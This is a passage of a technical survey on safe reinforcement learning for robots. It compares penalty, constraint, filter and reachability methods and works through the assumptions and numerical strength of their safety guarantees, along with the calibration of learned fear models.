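$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}$$

where the added ones avoid division by zero. A single number makes it easy to rank methods, but it also assumes a particular view of how much a violation matters. An agent with 100 successes and one violation scores 50.5. An agent with 500 successes and 20 violations scores 23.9. A designer whose robot knocks over wooden blocks might well prefer the second agent, while one whose robot operates near people would prefer the first.

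The ratio is also unstable when violations are rare. For an agent with 100 successes, the first violation cuts the score from 101 to 50.5, so a large difference between two careful methods may be due to one or two accidents. An agent that never moves scores 1, which is better than the 0.84 of an agent with 50 successes and 60 violations. The score also excludes the violations the researchers staged for pretraining.

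The separate totals, which the paper also reports, are therefore more informative. They show that Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the best competitor, or more often, in every simulated task except the block task with the moving arm, so it didn't achieve its ratios by doing nothing. The baselines usually had low ratios because they committed many more violations.

### When a penalty is as good as a constraint

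Penalties can work in principle, despite their weak results. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that if the agent must never fail, a large enough fixed penalty for failure is equivalent to a constraint. Above some finite penalty p*, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state where that is possible, and earns as much reward as the best safe policy. Penalties far above p* do no harm, because a policy that never fails never incurs them.

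The proof compares states inside the largest feasible set with those outside it. An agent that leaves the set may collect some reward before it fails, but then it has to pay the penalty. The designer only needs to make leaving worse than the worst position inside the set. In discrete time, a sufficient value is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

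T is the longest time the agent can delay failure after leaving the set, and R_U is the highest reward per step available outside it. R_leave is the highest reward for an action that doesn't lead into the set, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the agent in the set. V_min is the best safe policy's lowest value in the set.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and γ is 0.9. If failure follows within 10 steps of leaving the set, a penalty of 23 is enough. If the agent can delay failure for 50 steps, the formula gives about 2,150, because discounting shrinks the penalty to almost nothing by the time the agent receives it. With γ = 0.99, the figure for 50 steps falls to 68.

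The penalty needed also depends on the reward function. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay within a range of heights, with a reward of at most 1 per step. When it earned reward only for resting at its target position, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned reward for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be at least 111, because the satellite could earn reward while heading for a crash.

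The theorem assumes predictable dynamics, bounded rewards and a finite T, and it describes exactly optimal policies. A neural network shares its weights between safe and doomed states, so a huge penalty outside the feasible set can distort the network's value estimates inside the set. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis no longer holds in this case, and that very large penalties can also hinder exploration. This explains how larger penalties can be harmless in theory even though Ray and colleagues found that severe ones stopped agents from learning.

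The penalty in the theorem applies to actual failures, not to estimated danger. A later paper, *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025), shows what condition a penalty based on an estimate would have to meet to replace it. The penalty may start before the failure, which can reduce the size needed, but it must add up to zero for every policy that never fails. A trained fear model rarely meets this condition, because its output is usually above zero in some states where the agent is safe. A larger fear factor can therefore change which safe policy is best.

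### Policies that must stay random

The 2025 paper extends the theorem to agents that earn a bonus for varied behaviour, as in SAC. The bonus is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across actions, multiplied by a weight α called the temperature. With this bonus, the optimal policy gives every action, including fatal ones, some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe.

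The designer can still make the probability of an unsafe action as small as she likes. Suppose a safe action has value 0 and an unsafe one has value −10. The optimal policy takes the safe and unsafe actions in the ratio 1 to e^(−10/α). With α = 1, it takes the unsafe action 0.005% of the time. With α = 5, it does so 12% of the time, and the penalty would have to rise from 10 to 50 to bring the rate back to 0.005%. Once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, the most probable action in every feasible state is safe, so an agent that always takes that action after training never fails.

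The entropy bonus also helps by encouraging the agent to keep its distance from the edge of the feasible set. Few actions are safe near the edge, so the agent can't vary its behaviour much there and earns less of the bonus. Massiani and colleagues rewarded agents for leaning a pendulum towards an angle at which they could not hold it up. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright, and their most probable actions withstood more random disturbance. But in the same tests, a hopping robot trained at a high temperature sometimes learned to stand still.

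### Zero duality gap

The theorem on finite penalties covers only designers who allow no failures at all. For a positive budget, the corresponding result comes from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). For any multiplier λ, let g(λ) be the best score an agent can get when it pays λ for each unit of cost above the budget and receives λ for each unit below:

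$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \big[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d) \,\big]$$

This score is never lower than the best reward achievable within the budget, because the penalty never lowers the score of a policy that keeps to the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes g(λ). In many optimization problems, the minimum is still above the true optimum, and the difference is the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the budget.

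In the arm example, the fast grab scores best at λ = 20, with 10 − 20 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 9.4. At λ = 100 the slow grab scores best, with 8 + 100 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 9. The function g is lowest at λ = 50, where both grabs score 8.5. This equals the expected reward of the best mixture of the two that stays within the limit.

The proof works because a third policy can achieve any weighted average of two policies' rewards and costs. The achievable combinations of reward and cost therefore form a convex set, with no trade-offs that a multiplier would miss. When the policy is a neural network, the gap is small if the network can closely imitate any policy. Paternain and colleagues caution that most networks in use can't, because they output only the mean and perhaps the spread of a single cluster of actions.

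The condition that some policy stays strictly below the budget can't hold when the budget is zero, because costs can't be negative. Massiani and colleagues' theorem covers a budget of zero when the dynamics are predictable.

### A good multiplier without a good policy

With a zero gap, the right multiplier gives the right score, but training with that multiplier may not find the right policy. At λ = 50 every mixture of the two grabs scores the same, so an algorithm that maximizes this score could return the fast grab alone, which exceeds the budget, instead of the best mixture. In a more extreme example from the 2021 paper by Massiani and colleagues, a policy that always fails scores the same at the correct penalty as one that never fails.

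Ties between actions under the penalized score are common because the best policy under a budget often has to be random. A random policy can maximize the penalized score only if the actions it mixes are equally good. Each of those actions alone is then optimal too, so maximizing the score never requires randomness.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows how this affects training. An agent moves between three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer ones, and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem. But unless both multipliers equal 1, the best policy for the penalized score is either to stay in one outer place forever or to return to the middle as often as possible. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same.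 During training the multipliers rise and fall around 1, so the agent switches between extreme policies. It meets both time requirements on average, but none of the individual policies meets both.

This matters when a designer stops training and deploys the latest policy. With the arm, that policy could always grab fast, even though the average spill rate over recent training was exactly 2%. She should measure the failure rate of the policy she intends to deploy rather than rely on the training average.

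Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep updating the multiplier λ after deployment. The policy receives λ as an extra input and learns a good response to each value. λ rises when the agent violates a constraint and falls when the agent satisfies it with room to spare. They prove that the constraints then hold in the long run and that the reward is close to the best possible. This is reasonable for a robot that may spill milk but much less attractive when the harm would be catastrophic, because λ rises only after the harm has occurred, and a long safe period lowers it and makes the agent take more risks.

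### Filters compared with penalties

Filters have a guarantee much like the one for penalties. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent trained and deployed with a perfect filter can earn as much as the best safe policy. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest feasible set, so every safe policy remains available, and the executed behaviour is safe whatever the agent proposes. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, they observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

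So when no failure is acceptable, a large enough penalty and a perfect filter lead to equally good policies. But a perfect filter also protects the agent during training, whereas a penalty has to be learned from failures. The methods also differ in how well they work with a learned, imperfect estimate.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, compared a learned filter with several alternatives, including fixed penalties and the multiplier method of Yu and colleagues. The filter is a network that receives the state and the proposed action and outputs a corrected action. Its training minimizes

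$$\|a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{task}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\{0,\; Q_h(s, a_{\text{exec}}) + \delta\}$$

where Q_h estimates the worst future safety margin after the action (positive means a violation) and δ is an added allowance for error. The first term keeps the correction small and the second makes the action safe. This is still a penalty, but it now applies to the filter, which has no task reward to trade against safety. The task policy trains on reward alone, using the actions it proposed and the results of the corrected ones. This is the same idea as relabelling in Recovery RL.

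When no action is safe, many filters have no defined output. In FAITH, the same formula then favours the action with the least predicted harm. If λ is 100 and no two actions are more than 2 apart, an ideal filter chooses an action whose predicted harm is within 2²/100 = 0.04 of the lowest possible. When a humanoid robot had to keep clear of a person, the filter learned to let the robot fall away from the person after a hard push.

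In a simple problem with an object moving along a line, and in a Safety Gym task, FAITH earned the most reward of the methods that had no violations from feasible starting states. On a walking task with the humanoid, which has 29 joints, it was safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward earned without a filter. These results support using filters, but less clearly than the Recovery RL experiment does, because the fixed-penalty agents had no safety critic. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of having an estimate from the effect of how it is used.

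Comparisons with penalties also depend on which penalties the researchers try. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with SAC agents penalised either 1 or 1,000 per violation. In the Recovery RL experiment, the best fixed penalty for four of the six simulated tasks lay between those values. Researchers who test only two extremes can learn that badly chosen penalties fail, but not how well a tuned one would do.

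A fear model can also filter actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train several classifiers to predict whether a four-legged robot will fall within a fixed number of steps, and keep failures in a separate buffer, as Lipton and colleagues do. If a proposed action lowers predicted safety too much, the filter shifts it in the direction that raises predicted safety fastest. A penalty on the distance between proposed and corrected actions also trains the policy to need fewer corrections.

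In simulation, the robot stayed upright more often with this filter than with no filter or one based on a learned barrier function, both when its actions were noisy and when it was pushed. The horizon had much the same effect as a fear radius. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the filter tended to be too cautious, which reduced reward and sometimes the success rate.

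This filter makes smaller corrections when the classifiers disagree. That keeps unreliable estimates from causing large, erratic movements, but it is questionable because disagreement is also a sign of unfamiliar states, where the robot may need the most help. Ju and colleagues partly offset this problem by giving more weight to the most pessimistic classifiers, so the filter starts correcting earlier in such states, even though each correction is weaker.

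## Reading what each guarantee promises

Most of these methods come with a theorem, but the theorems don't all bound the same quantity. One bounds the reward an agent loses by using a fear model, while others bound the expected cost of the next policy or the share of unsafe runs in a dataset. Short summaries make them sound alike, as if each showed that the agent stays safe under reasonable assumptions. Before relying on a theorem, a designer has to check which quantity it bounds and whether its assumptions fit the robot.

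### What fear costs in reward

The λε bound of Lipton and colleagues limits the average reward per step that an agent loses because of its fear penalty. Here λ is the fear factor and ε is the fraction of time that the best policy for reward alone spends in the danger zone. The bound doesn't limit how often catastrophes occur, so an agent that crashed in every episode could satisfy it if it collected enough reward first.

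The proof nevertheless implies something about danger that the theorem leaves out. Let π* be the best policy for reward alone, let π̃ be the best policy once fear is subtracted, and let ε̃ be the fraction of time π̃ spends in the danger zone. Since π̃ does at least as well as π* with fear subtracted,

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) - \lambda\tilde\varepsilon \;\ge\; \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda(\varepsilon-\tilde\varepsilon) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi^*)-\eta(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; 0$$

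where η is average reward per step. The last step holds because no policy earns more reward than π*. The fearful agent therefore spends no more time in the danger zone than the original one, and any reward it loses goes with a reduction in that time. If it gives up 0.2 per step with λ = 40, it must spend at least half a percentage point less of its time in danger.

This argument requires an exactly optimal policy and a perfect fear model, which outputs 1 in every danger state and 0 elsewhere. The guarantee is also weak when π* is itself unsafe. If π* spends 5% of its time in danger, the guarantee allows the fearful agent to do the same.

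Less time in danger does not always mean fewer catastrophes, either. Suppose a robot has to cross a ledge that it could step off at any moment, so every position on the ledge is a danger state. A careful crossing takes five steps and never ends in a fall, while a dash takes two steps and ends in a fall 10% of the time. The penalty is 5λ for the careful crossing and averages 2.1λ for the dash, including 0.1λ for the fall. With λ = 40, the dash's penalty is 116 lower on average, so dashing is the better choice unless a fall would lose the robot more than 1,160 in later reward. A fear model trained on the outcomes of careful crossings might learn that they are safe, but the theorem assumes a fear model that treats all danger states alike.

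### Errors in the fear model

A second theorem covers a fear model that has learned from N labelled states. It bounds the return, with fear subtracted, that the agent loses by acting on this model instead of a perfect one. If the agent plans with its true discount factor, the bound in the proof is about

$$3200\,\lambda\;\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \ln(1/\omega)}{N}$$

and it holds with probability at least 1 − ω. VC stands for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different ways a family of classifiers can label data. With a VC dimension of 100, which is small for a neural network, λ = 40 and ω = 0.1, the agent needs about 131 million labelled states to bring the bound down to 0.1. With the fear factor of 0.5 from the Atari games, it needs 1.6 million.

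The 1/N rate normally requires that at least one classifier in the family makes no errors. That is unrealistic when outcomes are random, because the same position sometimes precedes a fall and sometimes doesn't, so it ends up in both buffers. The proof also measures error on the states the agent visits, whereas the real fear model trains on balanced batches from every policy the agent has had.

In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues address part of this mismatch. The current fear model was trained on states that the previous policy visited, but the updated policy visits somewhat different ones. To account for this, they add a term proportional to λ times the total change in how often the agent visits each state. If 5% of its visits move to new states, the total change is 0.1, because some states lose 5% of the visits and others gain 5%. With λ = 40 and equal discount factors, the term is 4,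 on a scale where reward lies between 0 and 1.

This term matters more than the first because extra data from the old policy doesn't reduce it. Low error on the old states also doesn't protect an agent that tends to visit states where the fear model misses danger. Lipton and colleagues expect the change between updates to shrink as training settles. The bound may therefore become useful late in training, but it guarantees nothing while the agent is still exploring.

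### Four assumptions behind SQRL

Srinivasan and colleagues do bound failure. Their theorem, that the mask keeps the discounted failure probability below the threshold ε throughout fine-tuning, rests on four assumptions:

1. The critic gives the true discounted failure probability for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε.
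3. The pre-training data cover every state and action that occurs in fine-tuning.
4. In every safe state, some action has a chance of leading to another safe state.

If the critic is correct for the policy in use and every action the mask allows has a value below ε, the policy's discounted failure probability is also below ε, because it is an average of those values.

The discount makes this guarantee weaker than it sounds. With the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, a robot with a 4% chance of falling at every step has a discounted failure probability of 0.085. This satisfies the bound, but the robot is almost certain to fall during a 500-step episode.

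The second assumption excludes this robot, since 4% is less than ε. If small risks never occur, the mask can block nearly every action that might cause an immediate failure, and the agent hardly ever fails. The low failure rate therefore depends largely on this assumption, which poorly describes a robot with noisy movements that can slip with a probability of 1% or 2% from many positions.

The fourth assumption is too weak for random dynamics. A state where even the best action fails 99% of the time satisfies it, but no action there has a failure probability below the threshold. The agent then takes the least dangerous action, and the bound no longer applies.

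Coverage is the hardest condition to meet, because the purpose of fine-tuning is to learn something new. A robot that practised walking at 0.3 metres per second will reach unfamiliar positions at 0.4. In another test, Srinivasan and colleagues raised the friction under the robot's feet by 25% after pre-training. The same action could then have a different result, so a critic that was correct before might now be wrong, even if the old data covered every state and action. They state that they make these assumptions only for the analysis, not in the experiments, and they name unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a topic for future work. The low fall rates they measured are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

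### Small risks add up

Another problem is that the agent no longer follows the policy the critic evaluated. The critic estimates the risk of taking one action and then following the old policy. If the agent takes a new risk at every step, these risks accumulate.

Suppose a backup policy is perfectly safe, and each action of the task policy has a 1% chance of causing an immediate failure. A filter that computes the probability of failure from taking the action and then following the backup policy gets 1% every time. With a threshold of 10%, it allows every action, and 63% of 100-step episodes end in failure.

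*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) deals with this by dividing the permitted risk among the steps. If the overall limit is ε and an episode lasts T steps, each action may carry a risk of at most ε/T. With an overall limit of 10% and 100 steps, the threshold is 0.1%, so the filter would block the task policy in the example. The theorem also requires a correct check of each action and a backup policy that meets the overall limit from every starting state.

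The guarantee depends on what information the agent has. If it has the exact transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If it estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. For an agent that learns only a safety critic, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the method converges, but this does not guarantee safety during training. Long episodes also require very precise estimates. A limit of 1% over 1,000 steps leaves a threshold of one in 100,000 per step, which is far smaller than the errors of a typical neural network.

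### Bounds on the next policy

Bharadhwaj and colleagues want a guarantee that holds after every update, not only at the end. They prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of the new policy is at most

$$\chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here χ is the permitted failure probability and ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate. Δ is the average amount by which the conservative critic overstates the cost advantage, so a more conservative critic lowers the bound. The last term accounts for the new policy visiting different states from the old one. It depends on δ, the limit on the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, and A_max, the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state.

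With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and A_max = 0.1, the last term is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 0.1}{0.01^2} \approx 140$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so a bound of 140 excludes nothing. Even with γ = 0.9, the term is about 1.3. Reducing it to 0.01 with γ = 0.99 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the policy would then barely change from one update to the next. The critic's overestimation is unlikely to cancel the term, because it would have to overstate the cost advantage by about 1.4 on average, which is more than the whole range of a probability.

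Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that the failure probability stays below a small number set by χ. The formula doesn't support this for ordinary settings. It also contains A_max, a maximum over all states, which nobody could calculate from the data because it includes states the agent has never visited.

The paper proves two more results. One bounds how far the policy's reward falls short of the best possible after a given number of updates. This bound includes a term equal to the sum of all Lagrange multipliers so far, divided by the number of updates. The paper argues that the sum is bounded because the multiplier keeps decreasing. But a decreasing multiplier can level off above zero, as it does when the safety limit restricts the best policy. The sum then keeps growing, and the term never shrinks to zero.

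The other result bounds total failures. If the designer tightens χ in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, the bound grows with the square root of training time. If failures grew at this rate, an agent that failed 100 times in its first 10,000 steps would fail 1,000 times in its first million, so failures would become rarer but wouldn't stop. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of states, so it is infinite for robots with continuous positions and speeds, such as those in the experiments.

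Achiam and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for constrained policy optimization. The expected cost after an update is at most the budget d plus the same last term. With a discounted budget of 25 and the numbers above, the bound is 165. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so this bound also rules out no policy.

Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep the new policy within the cost limit. It penalizes the distance between the old and new policies, and they concede that the penalty is steep when γ is close to 1, so the steps might be very small. Their algorithm uses a trust region instead, and in their experiments it kept costs far closer to the limit than the theorem guarantees.

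Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) object in *ProSh* that bounds of this kind depend heavily on the size of the trust region and never establish that an update is safe, even late in training. Their method gives the agent a running allowance of expected future cost. When the agent's proposed mixture of actions would exceed it, the method shifts probability towards the action that a backup critic rates safest. Their bound on expected cost holds throughout training and depends only on the backup critic's accuracy.

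This removes the distance between policies from the bound, which is an advantage. But the bound depends on the critic's largest error over all states and actions, so one badly underrated action in an unvisited state is enough to make it large, even if the critic is accurate everywhere else. Like any other limit on average cost, the guarantee also permits rare but severe accidents.

### Safety for all time

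Exact reachability gives a much stronger guarantee. If the value function for the safest policy is correct and V_h*(s) is zero or less, the robot can avoid failure forever from state s. The guarantee does not allow even a small probability of failure.

The guarantee can also cover disturbances. As Ganai and colleagues explain in their survey, the calculation can find the best response to the worst disturbance within a given range, such as wind up to a certain speed. If the wind is stronger than that, the guarantee no longer holds. A wider range protects against more disturbances, but it shrinks the feasible set and can make the robot needlessly cautious about combinations of events that rarely happen.

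Computing an exact value function requires a model of the dynamics, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. A grid with 50 points per dimension has about 16 billion points for a six-dimensional system and about 4 × 10³⁰ for an 18-dimensional system, the largest for which Fisac and colleagues trained a network.

Learning the value with a neural network avoids the need for a grid but loses the guarantee. Tabbara (2025) points out in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that a learned value may differ from the safety that the learned policy achieves from the same state. To address this, Tabbara uses conformal prediction, which sets a safety margin from errors on separate test examples and gives a probabilistic guarantee. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) cautions that a region calibrated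 in this way can contain a future trajectory with the promised probability and still be far from the full set of states the system could reach.

The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) controls the average rate of actions that the learned value function classifies as unsafe. Dangerous actions that the function misclassifies as safe don't count towards this rate, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

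### One certificate for many policies

The update bounds are weak because they use data from one policy to make a claim about another. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, avoid this by estimating the world instead of the policy. They limit the probability that an episode's discounted cost exceeds a budget d:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) > d\Big) \le \delta$$

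In this formula, δ is the maximum permitted probability that an episode's cost exceeds the budget. The constraint directly limits how often such episodes occur, unlike a limit on average cost.

The certificate takes four steps:

1. The learner draws n next states for every combination of state and action, and records how often each one occurs.
2. For every combination, it forms a confidence set containing all the transition probabilities that are reasonably consistent with these counts.
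3. It adds the remaining budget to the state. If the robot has 5 units left and incurs a cost of 2, it moves to a state with 3 left.
4. It works backwards from the end of the episode. At each step it uses the transition probabilities in the confidence set that make exceeding the budget most likely.

If the confidence sets contain the true probabilities, the upper bound holds for every policy in the class at once. The designer can therefore compare thousands of policies on the same data and choose the one with the most reward, and the guarantee still holds.

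The bound is conservative. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, safe arrival and failure, and 10,000 draws contain no failure. At 95% overall confidence across 10,000 state-action pairs, the confidence set still includes failure probabilities up to about 0.2%. Over 100 such steps, the certified upper limit on the failure probability is about 19%.

Lu and Yi prove how much data the learner needs. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the part of the total due to safety is

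$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)\,\rho^2}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ρ is a safety margin. The method competes with the best policy whose probability of exceeding the budget is at least ρ below the limit. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, this comes to 10 billion draws. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

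The learner also needs a simulator, or equivalent, that can start from any state on request, since nobody can place a real milk carton at every possible angle thousands of times. Each action must have only a few possible outcomes. The theorem also assumes a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among the certified ones, though finding one may be computationally hard. Small planning problems can meet these conditions, but a robot with a camera cannot. Even where the conditions hold, a change in the dynamics invalidates the certificate.

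### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses a fixed collection of recorded runs, some of which exceeded their cost budget, and needs no simulator or model. A network learns from pairs of short clips, labelled only with which clip is safer, and then gives every run a safety score. The method keeps the runs that score above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them.

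To choose the cut-off, someone checks 200 runs drawn at random from the collection and records whether each went over budget. The method first tests the top 15% by score, then adds lower-scoring runs until a test fails. With the paper's settings, the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of runs are unsafe.

Suppose there are 2,000 runs and somebody has checked 200 of them. The top 15% contains 300 runs, of which about 30 will have been checked. If exactly a quarter of the 300 were unsafe, those 30 would include five or more unsafe runs about nine times out of ten. The method therefore certifies the selection only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe.

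This kind of guarantee is called distribution-free because it assumes nothing about the robot, the network or the pattern of costs. It requires only correct labels and a random sample. A safety score that ranks runs poorly can't invalidate the certificate, but it makes certification less likely because more unsafe runs end up near the top.

The 10% limit is on the probability that the method issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong. If the method certifies a dataset in only 20% of possible samples, up to half of its certificates could be wrong. Haroon and Fleming repeated the sampling 2,000 times in each setting, and the method never issued false certificates in more than 7.8% of samples. But on one task it certified a selection in fewer than 1% of samples, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming recommend reporting an estimate of how often the method would certify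 alongside the certificate.

The method issued certificates on four of 15 simulated tasks. On the other 11, it fell back on a cautious selection and reported that it had no certificate. The imitating policies kept average cost within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. Policies that imitated only runs known to be safe did so on the same number of tasks, but that approach requires a label for every run. The comparisons and labels were simulated, with no human judges.

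The certificate covers only the dataset, not the policy trained to imitate it. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, under the 25% limit, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Small imitation errors can take a robot into situations that don't appear in any of the recorded runs.

The certificate still holds when the designer switches to another learning algorithm, because the data haven't changed, but it doesn't guarantee that the new policy is safe. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT, a method that normally needs a cost for every step, on the certified selections. All 36 runs stayed within budget, even on two navigation tasks where CDT had exceeded it by nearly 50% when trained on all the data. When they relaxed the limit on unsafe runs from 25% to 40%, CDT exceeded the budget on every navigation task with at least one selection,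 while simple imitation remained safe in 22 of 24 cases. CDT aims for high returns, and the unsafe runs often had the highest returns.

A designer who wants a guarantee about a particular policy can run that policy and count failures. If 299 independent episodes contain no failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure. Haroon and Fleming also test their finished policies and can certify average cost on 10 of the 15 tasks. Unlike the other certificate, this evidence applies to the deployed policy. However, collecting it requires running a policy that may be dangerous, and any further training makes it out of date.

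### The guarantees side by side

| Guarantee | Quantity bounded | When it holds | What must be known or assumed | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear, perfect model | Reward lost per step | At the exact optimum | Time the best policy spends in danger | A large fear factor; no bound on catastrophes |
| Intrinsic fear, learned model | Return lost through classifier error | After training on N labels | Labels from the states the agent visits | A shift in visited states |
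| SQRL | Discounted failure probability | During fine-tuning | Correct critic, full coverage, no small risks | New states, changed dynamics, no allowed action |
| RECREG, known dynamics | Failure probability over an episode | From the start of training | Transition probabilities, safe backup policy | Thresholds that add up to more than the limit |
| Conservative safety critic | Failure probability of the next policy | After each update | Largest cost advantage in any state | γ near 1, which makes the bound exceed 1 |
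| Constrained policy optimization | Expected cost of the next policy | After each exact update | Largest cost advantage in any state | γ near 1; approximate updates |
| ProSh | Expected cost | Throughout training | Largest error of the backup critic | One badly underrated action |
| Exact reachability | Worst future safety margin | For all time | Dynamics and range of disturbances | Approximation; stronger disturbances |
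| Bellman distributional certificate | Probability of exceeding a cost budget | For every policy in the class | Simulator, finite states, few outcomes per action | Changed dynamics |
| Certified safety curation | Share of unsafe runs in the training set | Before policy training | 200 correct labels on random runs | Wrong labels; no bound on the policy's cost |
| Direct testing | Failure rate of one policy | After training | Independent test episodes | Any change to the policy or its surroundings |

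## Testing calibration on visited and unvisited states

Many of these guarantees assume an accurate estimate, so a designer has to check hers. For states the agent visits often, she can compare the estimate with what happened next. If it is well calibrated, about 10% of the states it gives a 10% chance of failure will lead to failure. She has no outcomes to compare for states the agent has never visited, so an estimate that passes every test on familiar states may still be badly wrong there.

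### Correcting for balanced batches

A fear model trained in the way Lipton and colleagues describe would fail this test even with unlimited data, because training on half danger states and half safe ones inflates the output. The correction for the walkway robot works with any share of danger states. If b is the share of visited states from which a catastrophe follows within the fear radius, the true probability p follows from the model's output q:

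$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

If 1% of visited states are dangerous, the last factor is 1/99. An output of 0.5 then means a 1% chance that the state is dangerous, an output of 0.9 means about 8%, and an output of 0.99 means only 50%. To find b, the designer counts the states that came shortly before a catastrophe and divides by the total number of states visited. With a radius of 20, 50 catastrophes in 100,000 steps give 1,000 such states, or 1%.

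Other batch mixtures need a different correction. Ju and colleagues, whose classifiers predict whether a four-legged robot will fall, fill 80% of each batch with unsafe states. This makes the odds of danger in a batch 4 to 1 instead of even, so the designer has to divide the predicted odds by a further 4, and a predicted danger of 0.9 would mean a probability of about 2%. The correction is only approximate for these classifiers, because their training loss also includes terms unrelated to matching labels.

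The correction never changes which of two states looks more dangerous, but it matters when the designer compares the output with a threshold or multiplies it by a fear factor. With a factor of 40, an output of 0.5 subtracts 20 units of reward, while the corrected danger of 1% would subtract 0.4. Inflated outputs can still be useful as penalties. The successful *Cart-Pole* runs had outputs of 0.1 to 0.5, which would correspond to true dangers of only 0.1% to 1% if 1% of the visited states were dangerous.

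### Failures of earlier policies

The formula recovers the average danger over all the policies that filled the buffers, which may be very different from the danger under the current policy. Suppose the robot arm has tilted the carton by ten degrees 1,000 times. Early in training, 100 of the first 200 tilts caused a spill. The arm has since learned to steady the carton, and only 8 of the last 800 tilts caused a spill. The corrected output would be 10.8%, although the current risk is 1%.

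The designer could take b from recent episodes only. This lowers every estimate, but the danger buffer still contains the old mixture of accidents. If the arm used to spill milk mainly by jerking sideways and now spills it mainly by gripping too loosely, the model will still overrate the danger of jerking relative to that of a loose grip.

A better remedy is to refit the output to recent episodes that the model wasn't trained on. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe a standard method, temperature scaling, which converts the output to log odds, multiplies them by one number, adds another, and fits both numbers to the observed outcomes. The class-balance correction is a special case that leaves the log odds unscaled and subtracts 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99. But refitting requires recent failures, which are rare under a good policy.

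### Comparing predictions with episodes

To test an estimate, the designer freezes the policy and the model, runs new episodes and groups the visited states by their predicted danger. Neighbouring states share an outcome, so with a fear radius of 20, one fall produces 20 danger labels but only one independent piece of evidence. Drawing one state from each episode avoids counting the same fall 20 times.

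The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, weighted by the size of each group. When failures are rare, this error can be small even if the model badly underestimates the risk in the most dangerous states. Suppose a model rates 900 states at 2%, of which 18 lead to failure, and 100 states at 10%, of which 20 do. The calibration error is only one percentage point, yet the model predicts half the actual failure rate in the riskier group. A model that gave every state the overall failure rate of 3.8% would have no calibration error, but it would be useless for choosing between actions.

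The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), also reflects how well a model separates dangerous states from safe ones. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.0346 while the constant one scores 0.0366. The difference is small because most states are safe under either model, so a designer should also check the high-danger group separately.

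Recalibration works fairly well on familiar data. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) predicts from camera images whether a racing car, a cart pole or a small "donkey car" will stay safe for a given number of steps. Before recalibration, low predicted chances of safety were typically too low and high ones too high. Methods such as isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from predicted to observed frequencies, reduced the calibration error even for long horizons.

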